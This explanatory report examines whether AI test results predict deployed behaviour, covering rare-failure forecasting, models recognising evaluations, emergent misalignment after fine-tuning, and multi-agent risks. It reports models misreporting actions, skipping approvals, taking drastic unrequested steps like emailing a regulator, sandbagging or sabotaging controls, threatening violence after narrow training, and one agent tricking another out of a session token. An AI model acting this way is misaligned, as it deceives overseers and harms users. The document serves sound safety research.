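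## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A company can know how often its coding agent fails on a benchmark and still be wrong about how the agent will behave when customers use it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They also report that reliable safety testing has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

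Part of the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use would exist for any machine. Customers bring situations that nobody thought to test, and Bellot and colleagues proved that observing an agent in one setting may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. Real jobs can also last much longer than tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that in long simulated jobs Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it hadn't taken or skipped a required approval. It had fewer chances to do either in shorter tests.

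### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 test tasks without deleting a customer's files. It could still delete files in as many as 0.3% of tasks, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a deletion. At that rate, it would delete files about 3,000 times if customers gave it a million tasks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that a model will answer a prompt harmfully, rather than only recording whether it did. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. For one exact answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they can measure a one-in-a-billion chance without waiting for the answer to appear.

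Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *K* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *K* and *c* are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, then use the formula for a much larger *n*. Here is an invented example in which *c* is about 0.3, so that each tenfold increase in *n* halves the number of zeros.

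| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. Under the forecast, though, 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

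Small risks also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some errors were enormous, and the average was a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was less than 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

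They also forecast how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under up to 90,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had raised that probability above one half, the error was 0.14. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

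The method relies on users' prompts resembling the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ, and someone trying to misuse a model will probably change their prompts if the first ones fail. The method could also give misleading results if the model itself behaved differently in tests than in use.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model the transcript of a conversation or an agent's work and asking whether the transcript came from a test.

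Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that the nine models in the 2025 study scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The score is an AUC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5.

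Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. They chose up to five questions for each model, because wording that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies had that company's highest score. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Haiku is also smaller than Opus, so the rise at Anthropic may partly reflect size.

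The trend seems to have continued. In a November 2026 system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

Even a model with a high score may give different answers about whether it is in a test, depending on what it is asked. On coding tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 hardly ever answered "test" when researchers asked about the motive behind the work, but nearly always did when they asked where the work came from. Models may also be reacting partly to style. When six models judged real transcripts, which model had produced the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in their verdicts. All six rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

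A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, so asking directly probably gives an upper limit on unprompted recognition. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Signs inside the model

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness without asking the model anything. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal activity on test-like prompts and on prompts resembling real use, and took the difference between the two averages. They used this difference as a simple detector, called a linear probe, and tried it on new prompts. The probes worked better on larger models. The researchers describe the improvement as a power law, which would let people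 forecast how well probes will work on models that don't exist yet.

The law may be less regular than the paper suggests. The paper excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, on the grounds that they may have seen some of the test material in training. It also uses the best-performing layer of each model, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which could exaggerate the trend. But if the law does hold, tests predictably become a worse guide to how models behave as the models get bigger.

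What a probe detects in a model doesn't always show in the model's responses. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models and scored above 0.7 on all of them. They then collected 3,000 responses from each model to an honesty test. For every model, at least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign that it was being tested. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign.

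The probes may have picked up differences in style between casual chats and benchmark questions. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of several of the models in the "test" direction, those models remarked on being tested more often, so the probes' signal has some connection with what the models write. Other models remark on being tested much more readily. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

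### When does recognising a test matter?

Recognising a test only makes the result misleading if the model also behaves differently. Suppose a model treats a share *d* of tests as tests and mistakes a share *f* of real jobs for tests. It misbehaves at a rate *g* when it treats a job as a test, and *h* when it doesn't. Then

rate in use − rate in tests = (*d* − *f*) × (*h* − *g*)

If *d* is 0.9, *f* is 0.3, *g* is zero and *h* is 10%, the model misbehaves in 1% of tests and 7% of real jobs. If *g* and *h* are both 1%, a model misbehaves in 1% of both, however well it recognises tests. A company that knew only the 1% from its tests couldn't tell which of these models it had. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves more generally that ordinary test scores can't show how far behaviour in use differs from behaviour in tests.

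A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. The model might take a harmful step in the test because it has recognised that the files and people aren't real, and *g* is then higher than *h*.

Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests and oversight much more often than they act on that recognition. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 leading models from 0 to 1 on a range of tendencies. The models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, but only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming in tests and 0.21 for sabotaging the controls on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more aware models but was considerably less willing to act against monitoring than Gemini 3 Pro. These scores also come from tests, so a model that hid its tendencies well enough would score low.

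Doubt about whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use can stop an assessment. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment (whether its goals and conduct match what its developers intend). The model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### Making tests more like real use

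One response is to make the tests harder to recognise as tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues worked with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model generates a situation, simulates the people and software in it, and monitors how another model behaves. To measure realism, they showed the tested model a transcript of an audit alongside one of real use and asked which looked more real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

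It rarely did. The researchers then had the auditing model draft several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Ordinary audits chosen as more real | Revised audits chosen as more real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

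The revised audits were still far from 50%, but they changed what the models did. In ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 usually met an openly harmful request and refused it. In the revised ones, it more often went along with harm hidden inside routine work, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the revised audits. Much of its bad behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, whereas in the revised ones it raised its concerns through the proper channels.

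So the ordinary audits had understated one model's problems and overstated another's. The models may have behaved differently because they were being tested, but the revised audits were also longer, subtler and more gradual, which could also explain the difference. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the ordinary audits to predict behaviour in use.

When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many branches instead of on more realism, they found worse behaviour, but in less believable situations. An auditor could reasonably prefer the longer audits for finding the worst a model might do, and the realistic ones for learning what it will usually do.

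Developers can also build tests from real conversations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe a method published by OpenAI researchers in 2025, which removes the last reply from a real conversation and has a new model write it. They found that the earlier messages still carried traces of the model that wrote them, even after they replaced as many as nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. That helps a company with plenty of its own records, but old conversations can't show what people will ask for once a model can do more. Jones and colleagues make a similar point, that users may put models to work in new settings as the models become more capable.

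### Can a model predict itself?

The revised audits depend on a model's ability to predict what it will find suspicious. Binder, Chua and colleagues had already tested self-prediction in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training language models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that the records lacked. But this worked only on fairly simple tasks.

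A model that predicts itself well can also give poor advice on audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's advice made audits more realistic but often led them away from the behaviour they were supposed to test. It considered the audit's purpose in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Dishonesty is the more serious problem, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may also claim that it would behave well in real use.

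### Narrow training with broad effects

Test results apply to a model as it was when tested, but developers and customers often train it further. This fine-tuning usually uses a small set of examples of one task. Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were about killing people or taking over the world.

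The effect was large but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that training a model on examples of harm in one narrow task could make it harmful in general. The paper's explanation is that a model can fit the examples by learning either narrow or general harm, and the general solution is more stable and fits the training data better. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

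Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 sentences, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), did so in both training runs. Across all 13 models the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation. Most of that came from the few models with more than 200 billion weights. When the researchers trained the open models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned and the correlation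 with size rose to 0.90.

This is among the better evidence that larger models can be harder to predict. Someone who had fine-tuned only small models on insecure code would have little reason to expect the change in a large one. But the evidence concerns one unusual kind of training, and developers who know about the risk can look for it. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused the problem, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided the misalignment. Early stopping didn't work for the medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early.

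### Predicting the change before training

About eighteen months after Betley discovered the effect, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that people could forecast part of it. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the examples it was going to learn from and on 822 unrelated questions. The closer the activity on a question was to the average for the training examples, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training.

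The method would probably do worse as a real forecast. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. A forecaster would have to choose the layer before seeing the answers. The distance also shows only which questions will be affected most, not how harmful the model will be overall.

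Small details of the training data can matter a great deal. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote material in a different format, for example turning medical advice into computer code, the misalignment fell by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that the apparent improvement was largely due to differences in answer length.

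How well tests predict behaviour in use also depends on what people measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and that a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one behaviour. A company that tracked only the overall rate might conclude that fine-tuning had done no harm, even if the model had become much more likely to deceive customers.

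### One agent or many?

Even an accurate test of one agent may not show how a team of agents will behave. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, an agent dealing with an urgent outage had no access to a database of login details, but another agent on the same system did. The first agent pretended to need the second one's session token, which works like a temporary password, to reconstruct the incident's timeline. It then used the token to get the database copied.

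The first agent could not have done this in a test by itself, because there would have been nobody to trick.

Agents might also copy one another. Suppose a company tests its agents one at a time and finds that 2% cheat, for example by making a test pass without fixing the bug. It would expect about four agents to cheat in a team of 200. But if half the team sees a teammate cheat, and 40% of those agents copy it, about 42 would cheat. The company's estimate would be too low by a factor of more than ten, even if its tests measured single agents accurately.

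In this invented example, someone who knew both rates could still forecast the group's total quite well. But to learn the second rate, the company would need to test the whole team, including how its members are connected and what happens after one of them misbehaves.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Few forecasts of dangerous behaviour have been compared with what happened later. Huang and colleagues partly did this. They argue that a model could escape human control only if it has a motive to, is capable of it and can avoid being caught. They used 29 fairly cheap tests to score these three factors, then multiplied the three scores. A model that scored 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would get about 0.11 overall, and a zero on any factor would make the overall score zero.

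Huang and colleagues then put the 13 models through 400 longer simulations, in which an agent might, for example, shut down a rival program to free up memory. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitoring model missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, several of them closely related, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. When they tried to predict how each model would do in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores explained about a third of the variation.

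Greater capability didn't by itself make a model more dangerous. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Huang and colleagues also used the scores to reduce one Qwen model's failure rate from 32% to 22%, by choosing which bad tendencies to train away and telling the monitor what to look for.

But the outcomes in this study were simulations as well. The researchers built each scenario around the same tendencies that their score measures, and in some scenarios the instructions pushed the agent towards the harmful act. The results are good evidence that short tests can predict behaviour in longer ones, but much weaker evidence about what the models would do for a customer.

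A company can get that kind of evidence only if it keeps measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to the prompts users send. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model is to a behaviour it hasn't yet produced, and the company could revise its forecast as people find new uses for it.
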